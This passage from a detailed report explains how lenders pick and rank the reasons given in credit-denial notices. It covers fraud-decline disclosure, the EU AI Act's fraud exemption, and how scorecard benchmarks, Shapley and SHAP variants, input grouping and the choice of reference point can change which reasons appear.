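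Many fraud signals would also be hard for an applicant to check. Kount, another vendor, scores the risk of a customer's device and location and returns codes for what influenced the score. A 2025 announcement from Socure lists as signals the age of an email domain and how a person clicks through a form. An applicant can dispute a false late payment with a credit bureau, but the bureau has no record of how they filled in a form.

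### Honest applicants and fraudsters

The argument for keeping fraud reasons vague is that a specific reason tells a fraudster what to change. Cook warns that notices would let fraudsters "troubleshoot and improve their schemes". A denial letter can also help an impostor by explaining how to get a free copy of the victim's credit report. For this reason, BankersOnline's *Adverse Action Notice Verbiage*, a trade advice column, suggests that lenders who can't verify an applicant's identity treat the application as incomplete and list the documents they need.

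Fraud models also flag honest applicants. SentiLink mentions 700 as a common threshold for flagging applications, but it estimates that only about 41% of those scoring from 700 to 749 are fraudulent. It recommends checking flagged applicants against Social Security records before declining them. About 8% of queries to those records come back as mismatches, and SentiLink warns that a mismatch doesn't always mean fraud. An honest applicant declined for suspected fraud needs to know that the problem is their identity record, or they may spend months paying down a card that had nothing to do with the denial.

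Asking for documents works well when the lender needs them, but a lender can't lawfully use the request to disguise a decision it has already made. If it had enough information to decide, it can't give incompleteness as its reason, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. Yet Cook describes lenders putting strongly suspected fraudsters through repeated rounds of verification and then abandoning their applications as incomplete.

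A lender can often name the problem without revealing the signal, because Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted. "Unable to verify identity" lets an honest applicant know to find better documents without revealing to a fraudster that the same phone had appeared on forty other applications. The FCRA commentary treats a similar phrase, "unable to verify employment", as specific enough. But the phrase has to be true, so if the documents checked out and the lender refused because of the phone, "unable to verify identity" would be the wrong reason. The official comments on specific reasons don't define how much detail about the phone would be enough.

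A case against Citibank is a good argument against giving lenders a blanket right to withhold fraud reasons. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), staff reviewing applications for store credit cards treated surnames ending in -ian or -yan as a fraud risk, especially around Glendale, California, because they associated them with Armenians. In 2016 one employee asked a colleague for reasons to use in such a denial, and settled on "possible credit abuse". The CFPB found both discrimination and a failure to give accurate reasons. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and paid a penalty of $24.5 million. The agency ended the order early, in its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), but did not retract the findings. People made these decisions, but a model could learn the same pattern, and a blanket right to withhold reasons would make it harder to discover.

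Vendors' manuals and trade advice show what notices lenders could send after a fraud decline, but there is little public data on how many people get one, how often the reason is vague, or how many honest applicants clear their names. The claim that specific reasons help fraudsters is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument, much of it from companies that sell fraud detection.

### The exception in the EU's AI Act

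Regulation B applies according to what happens to the customer, while the AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts fraud detection, so its duties, such as documentation and human oversight, don't extend to fraud models. A European applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 if a credit model led to the refusal, but not if a fraud model did. An American applicant would be entitled to reasons in both cases.

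The scope of the exemption is unclear. One of the Act's recitals describes it more narrowly, as covering fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law", and the Act doesn't specify how to treat a single model whose output is used for both credit and fraud decisions.

Data protection law still applies to fraud models that make automated decisions about people. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice also ruled that a company that says an explanation would expose its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. A similar procedure for fraud signals would let someone independent check the real reason without revealing it to a possible fraudster. Neither the ECOA nor the FCRA provides such a procedure for adverse-action notices.

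## How the ranked reasons are calculated

The number that determines a factor's rank always depends on what the applicant is compared with. A three-year credit history is short compared with the longest on file, but may be ordinary compared with a recently approved applicant's. Changing the comparison can change the list of reasons, even on a paper scorecard.

### Points lost on a scorecard

With a scorecard, the lender can count the points an applicant lost against any of three benchmarks:

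- the maximum available for each factor
- the average earned by applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark
- the average earned by all applicants

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B gives the two averages as examples. It doesn't mention the maximum, so a lender that uses the maximum has to rely on the allowance for other methods that produce substantially similar results.

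The maximum number of points is probably the easiest baseline to explain to consumers. *Credit Score Reason Codes*, an article on Credit.com, gives the example of an imaginary consumer whose reasons are the scorecard questions on which he fell furthest below the maximum. FICO's codes appear to work similarly. According to myFICO, people with scores in the high 700s or 800s still get codes, generally where they are "just shy of getting maximum points". An average fits the CFPB's sample letter better, because the letter lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

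The invented case below applies a scorecard to an applicant with the same five weaknesses as in the earlier example. The notice again has room for four reasons. Each of the last three columns names a benchmark, then gives the points the applicant lost against it and the resulting rank.

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Just-approved average | All-applicant average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
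| Card utilisation | 20 | 75 (lost 55, 1st) | 45 (lost 25, 2nd) | 38 (lost 18, 2nd) |
| Short credit history | 15 | 60 (lost 45, 2nd) | 50 (lost 35, 1st) | 42 (lost 27, 1st) |
| Recently opened accounts | 10 | 40 (lost 30, 3rd) | 25 (lost 15, **5th, omitted**) | 24 (lost 14, 3rd) |
| Past-due payments | 30 | 50 (lost 20, 4th) | 48 (lost 18, 3rd) | 40 (lost 10, **5th, omitted**) |
| Accounts with balances | 22 | 40 (lost 18, **5th, omitted**) | 39 (lost 17, 4th) | 33 (lost 11, 4th) |

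Each benchmark leaves a different factor off the notice. Utilisation ranks first when losses are measured against the maximum score, because it is worth up to 75 points, but even people who narrowly passed lost an average of 30 points on it. Those people lost only 2 points for past-due payments, so nearly all of the applicant's 20-point loss on that factor is a difference from approved customers.

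Both average-based lists would be lawful. The list based on the maximum shares three of its four reasons with each of them, and they share three with each other. By that measure, the maximum-based list differs from the commentary's examples about as much as they differ from each other, although here it also changes which reason comes first.

An applicant may beat the average on some factors, which then drop out of the ranking, but nobody can beat the maximum.

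*Systems And Methods For Generating Adverse-action Reports For Adverse Credit-application Determinations* (Liu and Hafstad, 2020), a patent application from Bluestem Brands, adapts the maximum to a machine-learning model. The software calculates each input's contribution, in log-odds, for every record in the training data, and uses the best contribution for each input as its maximum. The lender can instead set the maximum at the cutoff for the best 5% or 10% of records, so that a few extreme cases don't determine it. For each application, the software subtracts the applicant's contribution for each input from that input's maximum, sorts the differences and reports the inputs with the four or five largest. It also converts log-odds into score points, which doesn't affect the order.

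Liu and Hafstad compared their ranking of a model's 22 inputs with the reason codes that a different process had given when it denied the same applications. Their top four inputs included the other process's leading reason in 99% of cases, but their top ten included its two leading reasons in only 66%. The mismatch matters because their method allows a separate process, possibly a neural network, to make the decision. A lender that used it this way would be explaining one model's decisions with another model's reasons, and Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors actually scored.

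### When factors interact

In a machine-learning model, unlike in a scorecard, one factor's effect can depend on the others. Suppose a model gives a reference profile a log-odds score of −4, which is about a 2% chance of default. If only card utilisation changes to the applicant's value, the score rises to −3. If only payment history changes, it rises to −2. If both change, it rises to 0, a 50% chance of default.

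Utilisation therefore adds 1 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, while payment history adds 2 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so utilisation gets 1.5 and payment history gets 2.5. These add up to the whole gap of 4.

A simpler method resets one factor at a time in the applicant's record and measures how much the score improves. In this example it gives 2 for utilisation and 3 for payment history. These add up to 5 because the method counts the joint effect twice. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that supplies underwriting models to lenders, rejects this "drop one" approach for machine learning because it can't account for interactions.

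Lloyd Shapley devised the averaging method in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. For *n* factors, the contribution of factor *k* is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The quantity v(S) is the change in the score when the factors in S take the applicant's values and all the others keep the reference's. The second bracket is the amount factor *k* adds to that change when it switches after the factors in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *k*. With three factors, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other two factors, and 1/3 when it contains both.

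Nair and colleagues proposed using a version of this called Baseline Shapley to explain denials. The lender picks a reference that its model would approve, then runs the model on every possible mixture of the applicant's values and the reference's. No other data are needed, but the number of mixtures doubles with each extra factor, from 1,024 for ten factors to about a million for twenty, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. (Anyone copying their formula should know that the version for denials lacks the "− 1" in the weights, apparently a misprint. Without it the contributions don't add up to the gap.)

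For a scorecard, Baseline Shapley gives the same result as counting the points lost against the reference, because the points add up and the order of switching makes no difference. The reference for a machine-learning model can therefore be any of the three scorecard benchmarks: an ideal profile, a set of applicants who narrowly passed, or a sample of everyone who applied. If the reference is a group, the lender repeats the calculation for each member and averages the results. Sudjianto and Burakov did this with 50 just-approved applicants for each simulated denial. Late payments were the largest contribution for 57% of the denied applicants, and revolving credit, which is mostly credit cards, for 26%. The formula works with any reference, so it doesn't determine which one a lender is justified in using.

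### A simulated credit-card lender

Nair and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted within 18 months. They took the distribution of each of the ten inputs from credit bureau data but simulated how the inputs related to each other and to default. Their model was a neural network, constrained so that, for example, an extra late payment could never lower the predicted risk. The reference was an artificial profile that combined the 75th percentile of each input and had a 1.6% chance of default.

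The applicant whose denial they attributed to credit age and inquiries had a 29.4% chance of default, not far above the lender's threshold. The gap from the reference was 3.24 in log-odds, and four inputs accounted for nearly all of it:

- credit age: 1.93
- credit inquiries in the past 12 months: 1.01
- credit-card inquiries in the past 24 months: 0.19
- average card balance: 0.11

The three late-payment inputs contributed zero because neither the applicant nor the reference had any late payments. Under Baseline Shapley, an input can't become a reason if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, however important it is to the model in general.

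The applicant had three inquiries in the shorter period and four card inquiries in the longer one, while the reference had none. The four card inquiries contributed much less than the three in the shorter period. Nair and colleagues thought this might be reasonable, since recent inquiries are more informative, or might be an accident of fitting a model to two inputs that usually rise and fall together. Combining the two inputs avoided having to decide between these explanations, and inquiries as a whole contributed 1.17.

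Shanklin and colleagues used the same procedure of grouping, dividing the gap and selecting the largest contributions, but they did so to study what would justify its ranking.

### SHAP and tree models

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017, and it is the most widely known family of Shapley methods in machine learning. SHAP fills in the missing inputs by averaging over a population rather than comparing the applicant with one profile, so the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

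There are two ways to take that average. Suppose the calculation already includes the applicant's card utilisation, 95%, but not yet the number of late payments. The marginal approach draws late payments from the whole population, regardless of utilisation. The conditional approach averages over people whose utilisation is also about 95%, and who probably have more late payments than most. Conditional values can therefore assign credit to an input that the model hardly uses if that input is correlated with one the model does use.

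Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who were researchers at the card issuer Discover, cite Regulation B as one motive for their 2021 paper, *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They recommend marginal values for explaining the model rather than the data behind it. Marginal values therefore suit a denial notice, which must describe what the lender scored, but the researchers show that these values can be less stable when a lender retrains its model.

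Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, models that add together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Calculating Shapley values for such a model by evaluating every possible set of inputs would take far too long, since fifty inputs can form about a million billion sets. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced a fast algorithm, now known as TreeSHAP, that moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of all possible sets that would reach each leaf. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the computation grows with the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4, that is about 128,000 units of work.

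TreeSHAP comes in two versions, which can give different reasons. The path-dependent version needs no comparison data. When it reaches a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. The interventional version calculates marginal values from a separate set of comparison records. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, whereas path-dependent values also depend on how the trees are built.

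That dependence can change whether a factor counts for or against an applicant. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a small example of two trees that use the same two inputs and make identical predictions but have different internal structures. Under the path-dependent version, one input contributed positively in one tree and negatively in the other. If these were credit models, one lender could list that factor as a reason for denial while another discarded it as favourable, even though the applicant's record and score were the same.

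The interventional version of SHAP avoids this problem. When it compares an applicant with a single approved profile, it gives the same result as Baseline Shapley. When it uses many profiles, it gives the average of the Baseline Shapley results for those profiles. A lender that says only that it uses SHAP therefore hasn't specified which version it runs or whom it compares applicants with, and both affect the ranking.

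### Why a group is not the sum of its inputs

Grouping related inputs can change the ranking of reasons as well as simplify the notice. When several inputs carry the same information, Shapley methods tend to spread the contribution among them, and Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that informative inputs can then fall to the bottom of the ranked list while less useful ones rise. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) similarly notes that, in a long list, a group of related inputs may belong in the top ten even if none of its members does individually.

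Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, suggest grouping features either by practical meaning or by statistical dependence, but say there is no gold standard. For reason codes, the two approaches can conflict. People often open accounts soon after a lender checks their credit, so a statistical method might group inquiries with new accounts. But FICO has separate codes for them, and a single stated reason covering both would have to be vague.

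Once the groups exist, the lender can calculate a contribution for each input and add up the contributions within each group, or it can treat each group as a single factor whose inputs all change together. The two methods can give different totals. Suppose an applicant's risk score is 6 points worse than the reference's, but only because of the combination of two late-payment inputs and a short credit history. If any one of the three matched the reference, the 6-point difference would disappear. Calculated separately, each input gets 2 points, so late payments rank first with 4 and credit history ranks second with 2. Calculated as groups, late payments and credit history tie at 3 points each, because the difference appears only when both are present.

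Jullum and colleagues proved that the totals agree if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group, and inputs in different groups are statistically independent. Baseline Shapley needs only the first condition, because it uses fixed reference values instead of averaging over correlated data. Nair and colleagues' model didn't quite meet that condition, as the results for their two applicants show. The sums below are calculated from their published figures.

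| Factor | 29% applicant: inputs added up | 29% applicant: as a group | 86% applicant: inputs added up | 86% applicant: as a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit age | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Inquiries | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The order of the adverse factors stayed the same for both applicants, but some amounts changed noticeably. For the 86% applicant, the amount for credit age rose from 1.57 to 1.79, even though credit age has only one input, because grouping the other inputs changed how the model's joint effects were divided. A change of that size could easily reverse the order of two nearly tied factors.

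In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart says it calculates SHAP values for individual inputs, adds them into predefined components and ranks the components by how much they hurt the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov caution that such sums are not, in general, the Shapley values of the groups. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which also take longer to calculate than the groups' Shapley values. Treating 50 inputs as 5 groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion, though lenders with tree models have less to gain because TreeSHAP is already fast. Regulation B doesn't require Shapley values, so using the sums isn't unlawful. But a lender that switches between the sums and the groups' Shapley values may change some applicants' reasons without changing its model.

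### From contributions to sentences

Software that ignores the sign of each contribution can fail to remove factors that helped the applicant. One version of the method in Liu and Hafstad's patent application selects the inputs with the largest absolute contributions. This is harmless if every contribution has the same sign, but otherwise it could list a factor that strongly favoured the applicant as a reason for the denial.

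A sentence such as "balances too high" also gives a direction, which can't be determined from the sign of the contribution alone. A positive contribution means that the applicant's balances raised the predicted risk, but in a flexible model unusually low balances might do that too. Upstart therefore calculates a "directionality score", which measures how well the applicant's figures fit the proposed sentence. If the applicant's balances are low, the system can choose a different sentence.

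A factor can affect risk in an unexpected direction. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet credit age added 0.40 to the applicant's risk relative to one set of approved applicants. They had designed the simulation so that, at high utilisation, a long history carried more risk than a short one. An accurate reason that stated the direction would have told this applicant that their credit history was too long. Regulation B lets a lender avoid this problem by writing only "length of credit history", which is less useful but harder to get wrong.

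Reasons based on missing data need their own wording. If someone declines to report their savings, a model may treat the blank as a risk, but giving the reason as "current savings and investments" would suggest that the lender had seen the savings and found them too small. Upstart says it writes "lack of information regarding current savings and investments" instead. Some standard reasons don't make this distinction. For example, code 13 in FICO's list (2013) is "Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown".

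A lender can identify the right factor and still state the wrong reason if it looks the factor up in the wrong table. In the 2013 list, code 04 meant a lack of recent instalment-loan information for FICO scores supplied by TransUnion, but too many bank or national revolving accounts for those from Equifax and Experian, the other two national credit bureaus. A broad group of factors also leaves the lender some choice about the wording. Sudjianto and Burakov group credit limit, balance and utilisation together because utilisation is balance divided by limit. A large contribution from that group doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or the ratio.

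Upstart also said it planned, by the end of 2024, to use language software to group inputs with similar meanings and a large language model to draft the sentence for each group. A person would review each new sentence before the company adopted it. Upstart does not report how often reviewers correct a draft or how often the directionality score changes a sentence, so its account does not show how well the design works.

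The system also needs a rule for ties. Scorecard points are whole numbers, so an applicant can easily lose the same number of points on two factors. Exact ties are rarer in machine learning models, but duplicate inputs can produce them. Upstart's account doesn't mention a rule for ties. Without one, the result depends on the sorting software, which often leaves tied items in their original order. The column order of a data table may then determine which factor goes on the notice. A lender can avoid this by deciding in advance which factors take priority.

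### Zest AI's check on its reasons

Zest AI uses what it calls proprietary extensions of SHAP. For neural networks it uses a related method, Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a reference point to the applicant's inputs and adds up each input's share of the change in score. Like Upstart, Zest AI groups inputs into reasons.

Zest AI then checks each reason by replacing the applicant's values with those of approved borrowers. In its example, an applicant named Marie has a 58% chance of default, and her top reason is recent delinquencies. With no recent delinquencies, her chance of default falls to 27% and the reason loses its top place. Zest AI repeats this with values from other approved borrowers and averages the results. In a real lending model, replacing the values behind a reason improved the score by 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and moved that reason down 5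 to 16 places.

This check would catch a reason that had nothing to do with the score. It is much less useful for testing the ranking, because substituting an approved borrower's value for almost any factor that counts against an applicant will improve the score. A factor that ranked sixth could pass, so the check can't show that the lender put the right four on the notice.

### Models designed with reasons in mind

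Some lenders try to simplify the reasons by making the model monotonic, so that the score can only move in one direction as an input gets worse. An extra missed payment, for example, never improves the score. If an applicant has more missed payments than the reference, Baseline Shapley then can't give missed payments a favourable contribution, so the lender can safely give "too many missed payments" as a reason.

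Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should meet this requirement where lenders expect a factor to work in one direction. In their simulation, the constraint did not reduce accuracy. The constrained network scored 0.797 on new data and the unconstrained one 0.787, on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from everyone else. But they had designed the data to imitate real credit behaviour, including one-directional relationships, so the constraint may reduce accuracy on other data. They also object to models whose predictions jump, including tree models and scorecards that sort people into bands. Two applicants with nearly identical records can fall on either side of a jump, and there is no sensible reason why only one of them was approved.

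In *Comparing Scores and Reason Codes in Credit Scoring Systems*, Equifax similarly promotes its own constrained neural networks as producing "logical and actionable reason codes", in contrast to unconstrained networks.

An additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so an input's contribution is the difference between two points on its curve, and switching the inputs in any order gives the same result. Some additive models also allow pairs of inputs to interact. For these, Nair and colleagues' method splits each pair's joint effect between the two inputs by averaging the results of the two possible orders, which is quick because it involves only two inputs at a time.

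Zest AI, which has a commercial interest in more complex models, opposes the push for such "interpretable" models. It argues that they usually sacrifice accuracy, and that even simple models need a separate calculation to produce reason codes. Nair and colleagues' result is a small counterexample to the first argument. The second argument is sound, because the scorecard at the start of this section is as transparent as a model can be and still gave three different lists of reasons.

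### Conditional weight of evidence

In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov proposed a different number for each factor, based on the evidence the factor provides about the applicant's risk rather than its effect on the score. The number builds on weight of evidence, a standard measure in scorecards. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers are close to their credit limits, the weight of evidence for being close to the limit is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. This value is the same for everyone close to their limit, whether they have a fifteen-year record with no late payments or a short one with many.

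Conditional weight of evidence takes the rest of the record into account. Suppose that people who match an applicant on everything except card use have a 10% chance of default, and that adding the applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of this factor, 0.81. A negative value would mean that the applicant's card use lowered the estimated chance of default, given everything else.

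To estimate a factor's conditional weight of evidence, a lender needs a second prediction that leaves the factor out. Sudjianto and Burakov compared two ways of getting this prediction, using simulated credit records for which they could calculate the right answer. Training a second model on who defaulted gave typical errors of 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the factor. Training it to reproduce the full model's predictions from the remaining information reduced the errors to between 0.09 and 0.18, but this method relies on the full model being accurate. They had designed the effect of credit age to reverse at high utilisation. In cases where credit age mattered appreciably, the second method gave the right sign 99% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary weight of evidence.

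A factor's conditional weight of evidence is not an adverse-action reason, according to the paper. A reason has to explain why the applicant scored worse than people the lender approved, and a factor can lower the score a lot while adding little new information. In the paper's simulated denials, revolving credit contributed an average of 0.42 to the gap in scores, but its conditional weight of evidence was only 0.19, because much of the financial stress that shows up in card balances also shows up in late payments and inquiries.

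If two inputs record the same late payment, each has a conditional weight of evidence of zero, because the other already contains the information. A lender that ranked reasons by this measure could leave the late payment off the notice even if it was the main cause of the denial.

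## What formal analysis shows about the choice of a ranking

A lender that calculates Shapley values perfectly still has to justify using them to pick the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined that choice, using the procedure that Nair and colleagues designed at Wells Fargo. They found good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but arguments both for and against how the procedure divides the combined negative effect of two factors.

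### Shapley ranking as a definition of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a particular input. Regulation B requires something similar, since the reasons must accurately describe the factors scored. But a list of factors can be read in several ways, for example as a claim that those factors alone would produce the bad score, or that the score would improve a lot without them. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four inputs and showed that three published tests of faithfulness give conflicting results about which explanation of it is best. More precise measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the tests measure different things.

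They then worked out which test the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly applies. For a notice that names two factors, the test replaces the values of a group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, then records how much the score improves and what fraction of the two named factors was in the group. It repeats this for every possible group except the empty one and the full set, giving extra weight to groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors. The test rates the notice as more faithful the more closely the score improvement and the fraction rise and fall together.

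Shanklin and colleagues proved that this correlation ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average Baseline Shapley contribution of their named factors. A lender that reports the four largest contributions therefore interprets "principal reasons" as the factors with the largest shares of the gap between applicant and reference, though Regulation B allows other interpretations.

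### When two factors do damage together

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which that interpretation looks doubtful. A short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

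The table uses these numbers to compare the possible notices. Utilisation could replace history in the second and third rows. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Reasons named | Correlation | Shapley values added up | Damage if only these two were adverse | Gain from correcting both | Gains from correcting each alone, added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delinquency, inquiries | **0.69** | **5.5** | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |
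| Delinquency, history | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | **7** | 7 |
| Inquiries, history | 0.51 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| History, utilisation | 0.43 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **8** |

An applicant who can correct two factors should choose delinquency and one of the joint factors. Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone puts history and utilisation at the top, but they are the worst pair to correct together because the second correction gains nothing.

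Ranking by individual effects can also miss the cause of a denial. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero. Shapley values avoid this by splitting the penalty equally, so if the penalty is 4, each factor gets 2.

But history and utilisation also got 2 each in the first example, so an applicant who corrects a factor with a contribution of 2 might gain 4 if the penalty requires both factors, or nothing if either one is enough to trigger it.

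Shanklin and colleagues don't estimate how often real credit models create these conflicts. In the simulated model from Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues highlighted two pairs of interacting inputs. One pair measures utilisation and the other measures debt. Grouping related inputs keeps joint effects like these within a single factor, but it doesn't help when the interacting factors need separate sentences, as history and utilisation do.

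### A reference close to the threshold

Shanklin and colleagues give three arguments for a reference point near the threshold. A denial notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The first example method in the official commentary uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score as its reference. And if the notice is meant to educate applicants, it should show where they fell short of qualifying, which may differ from where they fell short of an excellent record.

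In the Wells Fargo illustration, the applicant with a 29.4% chance of default missed the 25% threshold by only 0.22 in log-odds, but the reasons in the notice were based on the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and a reference at 1.6%. About 93% of that gap was between the threshold and the reference, and the applicant didn't need to close that part to get the card.

Nair and colleagues say the reference is commonly the best or nearly the best value of each input, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They also discuss using the nearest point on the approval boundary, which would show applicants the smallest change that would get them approved. However, the lender can only estimate that boundary, and a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

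The legal argument for a nearby reference is weaker than the other two, because the commentary equally allows a comparison with all applicants.

A lender that accepts all three arguments still has to choose which people near the threshold to compare an applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant who had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. They first compared this applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed. Delinquency contributed 1.87 to the gap between the applicant and this group. Revolving credit contributed −0.07, because the group also used 53% of their limits on average.

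They then compared the applicant with the 50 narrowly approved people whose records the model treated as most similar. All had been late with payments, but their average utilisation was only 27%. Delinquency's contribution fell to 0.61 and revolving credit's rose to 1.14, while the total gap hardly changed (1.76 and 1.75). Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, but the leading reason changed for 32% of all simulated denials.

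Both groups meet the standard that Shanklin and colleagues propose. The random group is better for explaining why the applicant did worse than borderline customers in general. The similar group is better for explaining why the lender refused this applicant when it approves others with late payments.

### Changes that can and can't alter the order

Some changes to a scoring system, however large, can't alter the order of Baseline Shapley contributions. The table assumes that the model and the applicant's record stay the same.

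| Change | Can the order change? |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all scores by a positive number or add a constant, with the same references | No |
| Move the approval threshold, with a fixed reference | No |
| Move the threshold, with a reference tied to it | Yes |
| Group the inputs differently | Yes |
| Convert log-odds to probability, with one fixed reference and no interactions in log-odds | No |
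| Make the same conversion in a model with interactions | Yes, with three or more factors |
| Make the same conversion with an average over many references | Yes, even without interactions |

The approval threshold doesn't appear in the Baseline Shapley formula. If a lender moves the threshold and keeps the same reference, different people may be denied, but anyone denied under both thresholds gets the same ranking. The lender would need a new reference only if the old one no longer qualified for approval.

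If the reference is tied to the threshold, moving the threshold can change the order of the reasons, even on a scorecard. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for utilisation and 22 for credit history, while people who narrowly pass average 45 and 50. The applicant has lost 25 points on utilisation and 28 on history, so history ranks first. If the lender raises the threshold and those who narrowly pass now average 58 and 55, the losses become 38 and 33, and utilisation ranks first. The kind of reference that is easiest to justify therefore makes the reasons depend on the threshold. That may be acceptable, since the applicant is facing a different standard.

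Grouping the factors differently can change the ranking just as much. If the lender in the joint-effects example merged history and utilisation into one factor, that factor would contribute 4 and rank first, although the two had tied for last as separate factors.

Converting log-odds to probability does not change the ranking of factors if the lender uses a single reference and the factors add up in log-odds. Whichever of two factors adds more log-odds also adds more probability, regardless of which other factors have already switched, so its average contribution remains higher.

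This rule does not hold when factors interact. In a model with three factors, the order of any two depends equally on how much more one raises the score than the other when each is adverse alone, and how much more it does so when the third factor is also adverse. Suppose inquiries alone give log-odds of −2 (a 12% chance of default) and utilisation alone gives −3 (5%). With late payments as well, inquiries give −0.5 (38%) and utilisation gives 0 (50%). In log-odds, inquiries are ahead by 1 in the first comparison and behind by 0.5 in the second, so they rank higher. In probability, inquiries are ahead by 7 percentage points and behind by 12, so utilisation ranks higher.

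*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that switching from log-odds to probability can change the most important factor even without interactions, if the reference is a population average. Its formulas cover two independent factors with equal weight in the model. Suppose utilisation varies twice as much as credit age across the population, and the average applicant has even odds of default. If an applicant's utilisation adds 1 to the log-odds and their credit age adds 1.2, credit age is the top reason in log-odds. In probability, utilisation comes first, adding about 22 percentage points compared with 20 for credit age. Because utilisation varies more, knowing it removes more of the uncertainty about the applicant, which moves the average predicted probability further.

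*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports a similar change in the order of important inputs after converting log-odds explanations to probabilities.

A lender could also explain the decision itself, counting a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. Kumar and Chandran show that contributions then jump at the threshold, so two people with almost the same record can get very different explanations. Because the decision depends on the threshold, moving the threshold can change the order of the reasons even if the reference stays fixed.

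### What a ranked list assumes about the applicant

A ranking can be accurate and still give an applicant poor guidance. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare reason codes with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have led to approval. They see reason codes mainly as a justification of the decision and counterfactuals as practical advice. They argue that both are useful only under four assumptions that often fail.

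The first is that a change in a factor corresponds to something the applicant can do. A person told that their income is too low might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment and could lead to another denial. Waiting for a raise would improve both factors. If length of employment ranked below the cut-off for listed reasons, the notice contains no warning about this.

The second assumption is that data alone can put different factors on a common scale, but the scale depends on whose data is used. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. This objection is weaker against scorecards and Shapley values, which measure every factor by its effect on the score. But they still ignore how hard each factor is to change, which differs from person to person.

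The third assumption is that the advice affects only the credit decision. But staying in a job to build up length of employment might mean turning down one with better health insurance.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, moves in one direction as a factor improves, and produces only a yes or a no. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, in which case "length of employment" doesn't tell the applicant whether a longer or shorter time in a job would help. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant reapplies. Because lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, the changes that would secure an expensive loan may not secure a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal that lenders should honour a counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model has changed. A reason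 code couldn't work as a promise because it doesn't specify how much has to change.

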